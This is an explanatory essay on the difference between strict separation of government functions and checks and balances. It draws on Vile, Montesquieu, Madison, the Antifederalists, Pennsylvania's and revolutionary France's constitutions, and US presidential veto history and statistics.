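# Strict separation of government functions versus checks and balances

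## Two ideas that share the name separation of powers

The separation of powers is the principle that no single person or body should hold all of a government's authority. A legislature, an executive and courts each hold a part. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh observes in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers* that every constitutional democracy rests on some division of this kind. People who accept the principle can still draw opposite conclusions from it.

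In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. Conservatives objected that the justices had failed to defer to Congress and the President in wartime. Liberals answered that the justices had done their job by checking detention without trial. A columnist for FindLaw, a legal website, explained that both camps could appeal to the structure of the Constitution because it contains two mechanisms, separation of powers in the narrow sense and checks and balances. Separation in the narrow sense keeps each branch to its own kind of work. Checks and balances let each branch obstruct the others, which usually requires giving it some part in their work.

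### Functions and branches

A function is a kind of government act. A city council that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour on residential streets is making a general rule, which is the legislative function. A police officer who stops a driver for doing 45 is carrying out the rule, which is the executive function. If the driver contests the ticket, a judge settles the dispute by deciding whether he broke the rule, which is the judicial function. In the Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers*, the law professor Saikrishna Prakash quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's 1825 summary of the difference: "the legislature makes, the executive executes, and the judiciary construes the law."

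A branch is a body of office-holders, such as a legislature, an executive or a court system. Functions and branches need not correspond one to one. If the members of the city council also wrote the tickets and heard the drivers' appeals, one branch would perform all three functions.

The word "power" obscures this difference. In *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, the political scientist M. J. C. Vile (1998) counts at least five uses of it in the literature: the ability to get one's way by force or persuasion, the legal authority to do something, a function, a branch, and the people who make up a branch. Someone who says that the powers must be separate may therefore mean kinds of work, institutions or staff. Vile also distinguishes functions from the "tasks" of government, such as defence or road-building. One task usually involves all three functions. To build a road, for example, a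 legislature votes the money, a department hires the crews, and a court may have to hear a farmer's claim that the state paid too little for his field.

### Vile's pure doctrine

Few writers on the separation of powers define exactly what they mean by it, so Vile wrote out an extreme version and named it the "pure doctrine". He concedes that any such definition is somewhat arbitrary, that few people have held this one in full, and that even fewer governments have practised it. He uses it as a benchmark for real theories and constitutions. The pure doctrine has four elements.

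First, the government must consist of three agencies: a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Vile thinks this alone does some good, even where the agencies share work. Separate bodies develop their own procedures, professional habits and loyalties, and an institution with its own interests is harder for one group to dominate.

The next element, functions, combines a factual claim with a recommendation. The claim is that every act of government is legislative, executive or judicial, and the recommendation is that each function should belong solely to its proper branch. This element is based on functional purity, the ideal that the branch suited to a function should perform all of it.

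The doctrine also bars anyone from belonging to more than one branch at a time. This is a separate requirement, because a state can have distinct agencies with distinct functions and still staff them from one circle. Montesquieu (1748) gives Venice as an example in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of his *Spirit of Laws*. One Venetian council made the laws, another executed them and a third judged, but all their members came from the same nobility, so he considered the three bodies "almost one and the same power".

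The last element is a prediction that if a constitution separates agencies, functions and persons in this way, each branch will restrain the others merely by existing, and no single group will control the state.

### Passive and active checks

The restraint in that prediction is a passive check that comes only from the division of power among several bodies. Vile calls this approach "negative". It can work to some extent. To punish a man for something he did, a government needs a law against the act, an official to enforce the law and a court to convict him. Under the pure doctrine, different people make the law, enforce it and judge cases, so persecuting him requires the cooperation of all three groups.

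If a legislature passes an act declaring that a field belongs to one neighbour and not the other, it has decided a private dispute, which is the courts' work. The pure doctrine forbids this but gives nobody the authority to undo it. An executive veto would be a share in lawmaking, and so, on a strict view, would a court's power to annul the act. Vile notes that the theory does not specify how to restrain a branch that encroaches on another. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, complains that Vile "spoils things a bit" by mentioning checks in his definition at all, though he accepts that Vile has only negative checks in mind.

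An active check, which Vile calls "positive", is a legal power to interfere with another branch's act. A constitution has checks and balances when each branch has legal powers to obstruct, reverse or punish what the others do. Constitutions usually supply these powers by blending, which gives one branch a limited share in another's function. James Madison, who defended blending in the American debate of 1787–88, called such a share "partial agency".

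The two ideals conflict because an active check gives one branch a share in another's function, which the pure doctrine forbids. A president who vetoes a bill takes part in lawmaking, and a senate that tries an official for misconduct acts as a court. In *The Federalist 66*, Alexander Hamilton (1788) reported the objection, made by opponents of the proposed American constitution, that a Senate with the power to try impeachments "confounds legislative and judiciary authorities in the same body". He replied that a "partial intermixture" for special purposes was compatible with the maxim of separation, and in some cases necessary so that the branches could defend themselves against each other. Nearly two centuries later, the constitutional theorist Geoffrey Marshall, quoted by Kavanagh, still called it unclear whether checks and balances are "part of, or a departure from, separation of powers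 theory".

Some checks are compatible with a strict separation of functions. Congress controls how much money the executive departments receive by passing statutes, which is its own function. Two chambers of one legislature can also block each other's bills while both do legislative work. The second case shows that the two ideals are independent, since a state could have plenty of mutual obstruction and no separation of functions. Waldron argues that a body that is half court and half agency does as well as a true court for someone who cares only about whether it can check, whereas someone who cares about separating functions must ask which kind of body it is.

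### The power to enact and the power to prevent

Montesquieu accepted that the executive needs a share in lawmaking, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip it of its authority. He limited that share to a power of rejecting, which he defined as "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another". He distinguished this from a power of resolving, which is the power to make rules on one's own authority or to amend rules made by others.

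Amending a bill counts as enacting because someone who can rewrite a clause can produce a law that nobody else wanted. Approval, however, adds nothing to the power to prevent. On Montesquieu's account, a king who assents to a bill merely declares that he will not use his right to reject it. Montesquieu gave his monarch only this right, and he thought liberty would be lost if the monarch could also enact laws. He concluded that the executive should take no part in the legislature's debates and need not even propose laws.

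Montesquieu's checks are not symmetrical. The legislature may examine how the executive has carried out its laws and may impeach ministers who gave bad advice, but it may not halt the executive's acts or put the monarch on trial. The courts have no check on either branch. Vile's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* (1998), a later chapter of the same book, explains that Montesquieu's judges only pronounce the words of the law and represent no social force, so they neither check others nor need checking.

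A power to prevent is the smaller intrusion because its holder can at worst leave things as they were. Hamilton drew a similar distinction between choosing and rejecting when he defended the Senate as the court for impeachments. Critics feared that senators would go easy on officials they had helped to appoint. He answered that senators "can only ratify or reject the choice" of the President, and may approve a nominee while preferring someone else, so they have little reason to favour that person at a trial. In practice the distinction is somewhat less clear, because a power to prevent can also shape laws that its holder has no authority to write. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers* (2016) notes that the veto gives the President a bargaining position on most legislation, and a legislature that expects a veto may well rewrite its bill to avoid one.

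### A grid of branches and functions

Under the pure doctrine of separation of powers, each branch of government performs only its own function. The United States Constitution also assigns each branch a main function, vesting the legislative power in Congress, the executive power in a President and the judicial power in the courts in the opening sentences of its first three articles. But the Constitution then gives branches smaller roles in one another's functions.

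| | Legislative function | Executive function | Judicial function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Makes the statutes | Senate consents to treaties and to senior appointments | House impeaches officials; Senate tries them |
| President and executive officers | President may veto bills, recommend measures and call Congress into session; Vice President breaks ties in the Senate | Carry out the laws | President may pardon offences |
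| Federal courts | Hold statutes unconstitutional | Hold executive acts unconstitutional | Decide cases |

Most of the off-diagonal entries are powers to prevent. The veto stops a bill, the Senate's refusal stops a treaty or a nomination, and a court that holds a statute unconstitutional deprives it of effect. A pardon cancels a punishment. Article II (National Archives transcription) allows pardons for offences against the United States "except in Cases of Impeachment", so the President cannot use one to undo an impeachment.

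A few entries do more than block. The President may recommend measures, which Montesquieu thought unnecessary, although a recommendation binds nobody. The Vice President presides over the Senate but has no vote there "unless they be equally divided", according to the National Archives' text of Article I. A tie-breaking vote can carry a bill, so it is a small power to enact. Impeachment also goes beyond blocking, since a conviction removes the official from office. The safeguard is that it applies only to certain officials and certain kinds of wrongdoing. Montesquieu listed impeachment among three exceptions to the rule that the legislature should not judge. Another of the three, softening a sentence that the law had made too harsh, resembles a pardon.

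It is not always clear which cell an entry belongs in. The Constitution does not mention judicial review, the courts' power to set aside statutes and executive acts, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as implied. Someone who regards it as ordinary judging, with the Constitution as one of the laws to apply, would move it to the diagonal. Kavanagh finds it strained to describe judges who strike down statutes as only applying the law.

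Treaties raise a similar difficulty. Prakash counts treaty-making among the powers traditionally deemed executive. On that view, the Senate's consent is a check on the President. Madison argued in 1793 that treaty-making is a form of lawmaking. Waldron points out that if Madison was right, the Senate may have its role simply because lawmaking is its job, and the President is the one acting outside his branch's function. The Constitution's text is the same on either view.

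### Why a partial separation still counts

In Vile's view, a constitution with entries all over the grid can still separate functions. He writes that a partial separation "does not cease to be significant simply because it is partial". Montesquieu's critics had said that he could not have believed in the separation of powers, because he let the branches interfere with one another. Vile answers that Montesquieu never gave each branch an equal part in each function. Montesquieu set up a basic division and then attached specific controls to it, which Vile describes as links between the branches, as opposed to a fusion of them. On the grid, fusion would mean nine cells of similar weight, whereas the American grid has three heavy cells and six light ones.

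The same reasoning applies to persons. Article I of the Constitution bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from sitting in Congress. The Vice President, who presides over the Senate, is a partial exception, and the clause does not address a person who is both a judge and an executive officer. Parliamentary systems allow much more overlap, since the legislature chooses the executive and ministers commonly keep their seats in the legislature. Vile also regards this as a question of degree, which depends on how many people may belong to two branches, who they are, and what authority they have.

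Vile allows for degrees of separation but names no point at which a partial separation stops counting as one. Kavanagh goes further and doubts that even the diagonal is secure. Courts manage their buildings and write their own rules of procedure, legislatures settle disputes over breaches of their privileges, and executives issue large amounts of delegated legislation (rules made under authority granted by statute). Much of this is internal administration that doesn't check another branch, and a defender of the pure doctrine could probably accept it by saying that each branch has a core function and some peripheral ones.

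Kavanagh finds that reply promising, but she asks what the core functions are. In many countries the executive drafts the important bills, and political scientists often describe the legislature's main job as scrutinising and judging them. There the executive does most of what Montesquieu called resolving, and the legislature is left mainly with the power to reject. This is the reverse of his arrangement, even though no bill becomes law without the legislature's vote.

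## Madison's argument for mixing functions, and governments that tried separation without it

James Madison made the best-known defence of blending in five essays published in New York newspapers between 30 January and 6 February 1788. They belong to *The Federalist*, the series in which Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay urged New Yorkers to ratify the proposed constitution. Hamilton also claimed the last two of the five, but most scholars credit Madison. The constitution's opponents, the Antifederalists, had objected that it ignored the maxim that the three branches should be separate and distinct. Madison replied that the maxim had never forbidden all mixing, and that no government could keep its branches separate without some.

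### How much mixing the maxim forbids

In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison accepted the maxim that the powers of government should be separate. He wrote that the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands belong to one person or many, and whether or not they were elected. George W. Carey (2009), in *The Separation of Powers in United States of America*, notes that this definition does not mention oppression or injustice. A council that held all three powers and governed kindly would still be a tyranny by Madison's definition, because everyone under it would depend on its continued kindness. Carey traces the idea to Montesquieu, who saw political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe.

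Few governments concentrate everything in this way, so Madison needed a test for lesser mixtures. He started from Montesquieu's warning that there is no liberty where the same person or body holds both legislative and executive power. Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the branches overlapped a good deal. The king could veto bills, and he made treaties that had some of the force of law. The House of Lords advised him, tried impeachments and heard final appeals. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could only have meant to condemn a system in which the same hands hold "the whole power of one department" and the whole power of another. Britain passed this test because the king could veto a law but could not make one alone.

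Madison then went through the constitutions of the American states and found none that kept the branches entirely apart, although several required it. The Massachusetts constitution, for example, provided that the executive "shall never exercise the legislative and judicial powers", but it gave the governor a qualified veto.

Madison's test would allow one body to hold most of the legislative power and most of the judicial power, since it would not hold the whole of either. In the next essay, *The Federalist 48* (1788), he tightened the test by adding that no branch should have "an overruling influence" over the others in their own work.

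### Why written limits and appeals to the people fail

Most of the state constitutions relied on precise descriptions of each branch's powers. Madison called such descriptions "parchment barriers" and thought experience had shown their weakness. He argued that power tends to encroach, and that in a republic the legislature is the branch best placed to encroach on the others. He wrote that it was everywhere "drawing all power into its impetuous vortex". Its powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, whereas one by a governor or a judge would be easy to spot. It also raises the money and usually has great influence over what other office-holders earn, and its members are confident of public support.

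Madison first cited Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, whose constitution explicitly required separate branches. Jefferson reported that the legislature had nonetheless decided many disputes that belonged in court and was making a habit of directing the executive whenever it was in session. Judges and executive officers were unlikely to resist because they depended on the legislators for their pay, and some for their jobs. The legislators could also put any decision into a statute, which bound everyone else. Jefferson thought the legislature could be oppressive even though Virginians had elected it, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one."

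Jefferson's own remedy was an appeal to the people. If two of the three branches agreed, each by a two-thirds vote, that someone had breached the constitution, a convention would meet to correct the breach. In *The Federalist 49* (1788), Madison granted that the people were the source of all authority and that this option should remain available for "great and extraordinary occasions", but he thought it would fail as a routine safeguard. A legislature could block the appeal by winning over one of the other branches, or even a third of that branch's members. Frequent appeals would suggest that the government was defective and weaken the respect that even good governments need. They would also inflame the public. He argued that Americans had written their existing constitutions calmly only because a common danger had suppressed their ordinary quarrels.

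Madison's greatest objection to settling disputes between branches by convention was that the legislature would usually win. Legislators are numerous, live among the voters and have friends and relatives everywhere, while few people know a judge. These connections would also get legislators elected to the convention, where they would judge their own conduct.

In *The Federalist 50* (1788), Madison argued against relying on reviews at fixed intervals to correct constitutional violations, though such reviews might seem calmer. If the interval is short, the disputes are still fresh and the same passions return. If it is long, the prospect of censure in ten or twenty years will not stop an assembly that badly wants something now. By the time the reviewers meet, the damage may be complete or the abuse too well established to remove.

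### Means and motives

Having ruled out written limits and both kinds of appeal, Madison turned in *The Federalist 51* (1788) to the internal structure of government. Part of his answer makes the separation stricter. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so the members of one should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and no branch should control another's pay. He allowed an exception in choosing judges, because they need special qualifications and because, holding office permanently, they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

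The "great security", however, was to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment. The means are legal powers, such as a veto, and the motives come from self-interest. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, and a man's interest must be tied to the constitutional rights of his office. A president who wants influence loses some whenever Congress takes over one of his powers, so he has a reason to veto a bill that would do this even if he cares little for the Constitution. Both parts are necessary. Virginia's governors may have resented taking orders from the legislature, but they had no legal power to refuse. A governor who had a veto but gained nothing by protecting his office might not use that power.

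Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, Madison wanted to weaken it by splitting it into two chambers chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. He considered giving the president an absolute veto, but feared that a president would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead that some connection between the president and the Senate might lead senators to defend the president's rights.

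Of the safeguards Madison defended, only the veto and the link with the Senate mix functions. A second chamber does not, and independence in pay and appointment is strict separation. Even if the safeguards succeeded together, that would not prove that mixing functions was responsible.

Madison also argues by eliminating alternatives, but he considers only a few. In these five essays he does not discuss whether independent courts could enforce the written limits, which would make those limits much stronger. He assumes that office-holders will identify with their branch, though many identify more with a party. He also treats the legislature as the main danger, but Carey finds that the presidency has since become the predominant branch, often to Congress's detriment.

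### The Antifederalist objection

Some Antifederalists worried as much about blame as about concentrated power. Samuel Bryan, a Pennsylvanian writing as "Centinel", published *Centinel I* (1787) four months before Madison's essay on ambition. He attacked John Adams's similar theory, in which office-holders are selfish and three powers with opposed interests hold each other in balance. Bryan thought this balance would not last a day, because people differ in talent and industry, so one side would pull ahead and use each gain to make another. He also asked how the public good could come out of "such jarring adverse interests".

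Centinel's alternative was responsibility to the voters, which he thought required a simple government. He argued that most people do not follow politics closely. If the plan has several "orders", some voters will blame the senate for an abuse and others the house, and their votes at the next election will work against each other. If they elect a single legislature for short terms, with compulsory rotation and a separate executive and judiciary, they "cannot mistake the authors" of a grievance and can vote them out. In *Centinel II* (1787), he complained that senators would serve six-year terms and, with no rule of rotation, might remain for life.

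The minority in Pennsylvania's ratifying convention made a related objection to the Senate, which would have a part in all three functions. In *The Address and Reasons of Dissent of the Minority of the Convention*, dated 12 December 1787, they condemned an "undue and dangerous mixture of the powers of government". They shared the worry, which Hamilton later tried to answer, that senators would go easy on officials they had helped to appoint, and they asked who would try the senators themselves. They calculated that a president and ten senators, two thirds of the smallest quorum, could make a treaty that overrode the laws of every state. They added that a president who depended on the leading senators could use the pardon to protect his allies among them.

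The minority proposed moving the Senate's executive work to a small council. The president would need the council's agreement to act, and each councillor would be personally responsible for his recorded opinion. They accepted that the president needed a check, but wanted it to come from within the executive branch, where the public could see who had advised what.

Madison's whole-power test answers the charge of concentration fairly well, since the Senate cannot pass a law without the House or appoint anyone the President has not nominated. It does not answer the complaint that sharing a power makes it hard to assign blame. When an appointment goes badly, the President can say that the Senate approved it, and senators can say that he chose the candidate. But even voters who know which assembly wronged them must wait for the next election, which may not help them if they are an unpopular minority.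 Madison made a similar point when he called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and then insisted on "auxiliary precautions".

### The separation amendment of 1789

The Pennsylvania minority's *Address and Reasons of Dissent* also proposed an amendment requiring "that the legislative, executive, and judicial powers be kept separate". In June 1789 Madison, by then a member of the House of Representatives, included a version of this idea among the amendments he offered to the new Constitution. His text barred each branch from exercising the powers vested in the other two.

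When the House debated the clause in August, Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought it unnecessary because the Constitution already assigned each branch its business. Madison replied that the clause would please the public and might settle some doubts about interpretation. The House passed it as the sixteenth of seventeen articles. On 5 September, *Centinel Revived XXVII* (1789) repeated the complaint about an "undue and dangerous mixture" almost word for word. Two days later the Senate rejected the article. The Senate then met in private and its journal records no reasons, so any account of the senators' motives is guesswork.

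The amendment would probably not have removed any of the blending that the Antifederalists disliked. It protected the powers that the Constitution had vested in each branch, including the Senate's power to try impeachments. It would have barred a branch from taking more power than the Constitution gave it, but it was a parchment barrier, and Madison had argued the year before that such barriers do not work. He may have proposed it anyway because he had become more hopeful about enforcement. In the speech that introduced his amendments, he predicted that independent judges would defend the rights they listed against the legislature and the executive, a remedy he had not discussed in the five essays.

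### Pennsylvania, 1776–1790

The simple government Bryan described was Pennsylvania's, under the constitution it adopted in 1776. Vile, who defined the pure doctrine, regards that constitution and Vermont's as the doctrine's most extreme expressions in America (*Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers*, 1998). He notes that other historians have often denied that Pennsylvania separated powers at all, but he thinks they mistook the absence of checks and balances for an absence of separation.

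Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution created a single-chamber Assembly and a directly elected executive council of twelve, and nobody could sit in both. The council had no veto, and the only check on ordinary lawmaking was that the Assembly had to print public bills for the people to consider before it passed them. Every seven years, voters were to elect a Council of Censors to inquire whether the legislature and the executive had stayed within their powers. The constitution's defenders relied on the idea that each branch had its own kind of work. One of them, writing as "A.B." in 1784, argued that each branch held all the authority that naturally belonged to it, and that any power the text had put in the wrong place should be read as narrowly as possible.

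Even so, the state did not separate the functions completely. Madison noted that the Assembly had the larger say in choosing the council's president, that the council tried impeachments, and that its members were also justices of the peace. The Assembly could apparently remove judges. But none of these arrangements let anyone stop the Assembly.

Pennsylvania's first Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784, and Madison used its findings as his second example of "parchment barriers" that failed. Both parties on the council accepted most of the facts. The Assembly had passed many laws without printing them first, for no apparent need. It had violated the right to trial by jury, taken over executive powers, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and frequently decided cases that belonged in court. The executive had also broken the constitution often. Madison excused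 it because the war had caused many of its breaches and most of the others had followed the legislature's wishes.

The censors agreed much less on the remedy. Vile relates that the Republicans, who opposed the constitution, held the majority at first and proposed restoring some of the old checks. The Radicals, who supported the constitution, gained control in June 1784. They also published a long list of the Assembly's abuses, but included only those from the period when the Republicans ran it. They concluded that the constitution was sound and that the men in office were at fault.

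For Madison, this confirmed his case against periodic review. Many of the censors had sat in the Assembly or on the executive council during the years under examination, and some had sponsored or opposed the measures they were judging. The same members opposed each other in every vote, however minor the question, which he took as proof that "passion, not reason" had governed their decisions. As far as he knew, the censors' rulings had changed nothing in practice. In one dispute, the Assembly had apparently rejected their interpretation and prevailed.

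Only the Council of Censors could lawfully recommend changes to the constitution, but in 1789 the Assembly called a convention without it. The new constitution of 1790 created a senate alongside the house, a single governor elected by the voters, and a veto that two thirds of each chamber could override. It also gave judges tenure during good behaviour and abolished the Council.

### France, 1791–1799

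French revolutionaries were more committed to the principle of separation of powers than most Americans were. In 1789 they wrote it into Article 16 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man, and they rejected the English system of mutual checks because they associated it with corruption and aristocratic privilege. Vile attributes much of this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's distinction between willing a law, which only the people may do, and carrying it out. The Abbé Sieyès, a leading constitutional thinker of the Revolution, applied the distinction to an elected assembly, which would will the law, and a king, who would carry it out. He argued that the king had no right to take part in making law and so should have no veto. In his theory, the branches did not need to check each other because each drew its authority from the people, who could take it back.

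The count of Mirabeau proposed that the king's ministers sit in the assembly, where members could question them daily and where those who would carry out a law could help shape it. The majority refused because they feared the king would bribe deputies with offices. The constitution of 1791 barred members from ministerial posts during their term and for two years afterwards. The king could neither propose laws nor dissolve the single-chamber assembly, and the courts could not interfere with legislation or the acts of administrators.

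Despite Sieyès's objections, the king kept a suspensive veto, which is the main reason not to call the constitution a pure separation of functions. A bill he rejected became law only if the next two legislatures passed it again. Since each legislature sat for two years, he could delay a bill for several years.

The system set up by France's 1791 constitution lasted less than a year. Louis XVI had tried to flee in June 1791, before he accepted the constitution. That autumn he vetoed decrees against nobles who had emigrated and against priests who refused an oath of loyalty. The assembly responded by supervising his ministers more and more closely through its committees. War began in April 1792, and the king issued further vetoes. An insurrection on 10 August ended the monarchy in practice.

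Vile attributes the collapse to the constitution's assumption that the branches would naturally work in harmony. But the king and the assembly fought over an active check, the veto, which suggests that this was not quite a failure of pure separation. The veto let the king block the assembly for years, but he could not dissolve it and let the voters decide. The assembly could impeach a minister before a high court but could not replace him over policy. The veto therefore turned a disagreement into a stalemate that nobody had lawful means to end.

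France's National Convention, which governed from September 1792, took over every kind of government business but still insisted that no deputy could be a minister. The ministers became clerks who submitted all their decisions to its committees, and in April 1794 the Convention abolished their posts. France thus kept a strict separation of persons while one body held all the power.

After the Terror, the Convention tried again with the constitution of 1795, which had two legislative chambers and an executive of five directors. The legislature chose the directors but could remove them only by impeachment, and the directors had no veto. When a deputy named Ehrmann proposed one on the American model, other members protested fiercely. Antoine Thibaudeau, speaking for the drafting committee, argued that an upper chamber would restrain the legislature enough. Sieyès by then saw the difficulty more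 clearly and told the Convention, "Unity alone is despotism, division alone is anarchy." He proposed an elaborate set of bodies, including a constitutional jury to hear complaints of unconstitutional acts, but the Convention found the scheme too complicated.

The Directory's politicians soon settled their disputes by force. The 1797 elections brought many royalists into the legislature, which three of the five directors opposed. Those three sent in troops on 4 September, arrested opponents in the legislature, drove out their two colleagues and annulled the elections in forty-nine departments. In May 1798 the government unseated more than a hundred newly elected deputies, most of them on the left. In June 1799 the legislature forced three directors from office. In November, General Bonaparte overthrew the system with the help of Sieyès, who had become a director.

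The first of these coups fits the idea of a deadlock between branches with no lawful way out. The second does not, because the outgoing legislature voted for the purge, and so the two branches worked together against the voters.

| | Pennsylvania, 1776 | France, 1791 | France, 1795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | One chamber | One chamber | Two chambers |
| Executive | Council of twelve, elected by voters | Hereditary king | Five directors, chosen by the legislature |
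| Executive veto | None | Suspensive | None |
| Executive power to dissolve the legislature | None | None | None |
| How it ended | New constitution, 1790 | Insurrection, 1792 | Coup, 1799 |

### War, faction and legislative supremacy

Vile concludes that the separation of powers, when it stands alone as a theory of government, has "uniformly failed" to support an effective and stable political system. All three governments in the table failed, but each also had other troubles.

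War is the simplest rival explanation. Pennsylvania's government spent most of its first seven years fighting Britain. Madison admitted that the war accounted for some of the Assembly's breaches but blamed most of them on "an ill constituted government", though he gave no count. The kinds of breach partly support him. Wartime inflation could explain why the Assembly kept changing the judges' salaries, but it is hard to see why the war would have required it to decide lawsuits. The objection applies at least as much to his other example, since Jefferson was also describing a state at war. War mattered more in France, where it made the king's vetoes look like treason and later led the Directory to depend on its generals.

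The Radicals blamed faction, or, as they put it, the wrong men in office. Vile replies that constitutions exist to contain politicians who profess constitutional principles and then break them. Madison thought it foolish to wait for a time without parties, because parties disappear only when a people is terrified or no longer free. These are good answers for Pennsylvania, where the parties kept holding elections while they quarrelled over the constitution, but they are weaker for France, where many royalists and republicans did not accept each other's right to govern. If the directors could have dissolved the legislature in 1797, the voters might well have returned the same royalists, leaving the directors with the same choice between yielding and sending for the army.

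Madison himself partly blamed legislative supremacy. No one in Pennsylvania could stop the Assembly, so it took over work that belonged to the other branches. But the same facts also support a remedy that doesn't mix functions. Virginia's judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and Pennsylvania's legislature could remove judges from their posts. Secure salaries and tenure would correct these defects of separation, and a supporter of strict separation could accept both. Pennsylvania introduced secure tenure, a second chamber and the veto together in 1790, so its later history cannot show which helped most. Madison also wrote that no state had adequately provided for keeping its branches separate in practice, and he included New York and Massachusetts, which already had vetoes. The French Directory is a poor example of legislative supremacy because its executive purged the legislature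 in 1797.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because Vile observes that the pure doctrine tended to appear where the atmosphere was most revolutionary. Governments born in revolutions are fragile whatever their structure, so a short list of failures among them is weaker evidence than "uniformly" suggests. The evidence is better for Vile's narrower point that the pure doctrine gives nobody a lawful way to stop a branch that oversteps, as individual cases in Pennsylvania show. It is much less certain that this defect also brings governments down.

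Vermont fits the verdict least well. Its settlers, in revolt against both New York and Britain, based their 1777 constitution on Pennsylvania's, with a single chamber and a Council of Censors. A 1786 revision let the governor and his council delay a bill until the next session, so pure separation did not last long there either. This check was much weaker than the veto Pennsylvania adopted four years later. Vermont had few other checks, yet it kept its single chamber until 1836 and its censors until 1870.

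## How the veto and judicial review stop laws

Pennsylvania's 1790 constitution gave its governor a veto, as the federal Constitution had already done for the President. The veto stops a bill before it becomes law, and judicial review stops a law that the legislature has already passed. Both are mainly powers to prevent, but people who want each branch to keep to its own function raise different objections to each.

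### Presentment, return and override

Article I of the Constitution sets out how the President shares in the legislative function. After both chambers of Congress pass the same text, they present it to the President, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. If he signs the bill, it becomes law. If he objects, he returns it with his reasons to the chamber where it began. That chamber copies his objections into its journal and votes again. If two thirds support the bill, it goes to the other chamber, and if two thirds there agree, it becomes law without his signature.

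If the President does nothing for ten days, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and he cannot return it. In that case the bill fails, which Americans call a pocket veto. Congress cannot override a pocket veto and would have to pass the bill again from the start.

Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, provided that a majority of the chamber is present. If everyone votes, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The same procedure applies to joint resolutions, which Congress uses to end national emergencies and military operations.

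### Hamilton's two reasons

In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton argued that the President needed a veto mainly to defend himself against the legislature. Without it, the legislature could strip him of his authority by a series of resolutions or destroy it in a single vote. Hamilton added that a veto would protect the public from bad laws passed through "haste, inadvertence, or design".

Self-defence justifies vetoing only bills that encroach on the executive. A defender of strict separation might accept such vetoes because they protect the boundary between the branches. The argument that the veto prevents bad laws justifies vetoing any bill, and it requires the President to judge the merits of legislation, which is the legislature's work. Woodrow Wilson, then a young political scientist, wrote in *Congressional Government* (1885) that a President using the veto acts "not as the executive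 but as a third branch of the legislature".

Hamilton defended the veto against the objection that one man is unlikely to be wiser than a whole assembly. He replied that the veto assumes only that a legislature sometimes makes mistakes and would benefit from looking at a bill twice. He admitted that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones, but he thought that constant changes in the law did more harm than the loss of a few good bills. This last argument favours existing law, and it is much less persuasive when the bill would repeal a bad law.

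Hamilton expected Presidents to be cautious and feared they would use the veto too rarely, since even the British king, whose position was far stronger, had not refused a bill for a long time. He thought Congress's power to override a veto would help, because a timid President would find it easier to send a bill back for another vote than to kill it on his own authority.

### How often presidents use the veto

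George Washington issued the first veto on 5 April 1792. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Presidential Vetoes*, Congress first overrode one on 3 March 1845, the last full day of John Tyler's presidency. The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* gives a total of 2,597 vetoes from 1789 to the start of Trump's second term, and Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* lists two in that term, both from December 2025. The total in April 2026 was therefore 2,599.

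Congress has overridden few vetoes. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019) counted 111 overrides up to July 2019. The Spokesman-Review lists only one in Trump's first term, which came after that count, and none under Joe Biden. These 112 overrides are 4.3 per cent of all vetoes.

That figure understates Congress's strength because it includes pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress overrode 111 of 1,510 regular vetoes, or 7.4 per cent. For regular vetoes since 1961, the count was 38 of 245, and adding later vetoes brings it to 39 of 268, or about one in seven.

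The two vetoes of December 2025 show how much harder it is to override a veto than to pass a bill. One bill would have eased repayment terms for a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other would have enlarged a reserved area for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both had passed each chamber by voice vote or unanimous consent. Trump cited cost for both vetoes but also complained that the tribe had obstructed his immigration policies. Crerar (2025), in *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline*, noted that Trump had publicly promised to retaliate against Colorado for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted of crimes connected with the 2020 election.

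On 8 January 2026 the House sustained both vetoes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026) reported that some members of both parties regarded them as retribution. According to the Durango Herald, 35 Republicans voted to override the veto of the Colorado bill and 24 voted to override the veto of the Florida bill. Neither bill threatened the President's powers, so Hamilton's main reason for the veto does not apply, and it is hard to see haste or design in a pipeline loan that nobody in Congress had opposed. The override votes were a better measure of how many Republicans would defy the President than of how many liked the bills.

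### Veto threats and the content of bills

Veto counts leave out bills that Congress rewrote to avoid a veto. Hamilton predicted that the veto would often have a "silent and unperceived, though forcible, operation", because legislators who expected an obstacle would not attempt what they would otherwise rush into.

The political scientist Charles Cameron used American legislation from 1945 to 1992 in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) to test a model of the veto as part of a negotiation. In the model, Congress does not know exactly what the President will accept. A President can therefore threaten to veto a bill that he would prefer to no bill at all, and can even veto it in the hope of a better version later. Cameron found that threats usually brought concessions, that concessions usually prevented the veto, and that larger concessions prevented it more reliably. Presidents seldom vetoed bills they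 had not threatened to veto.

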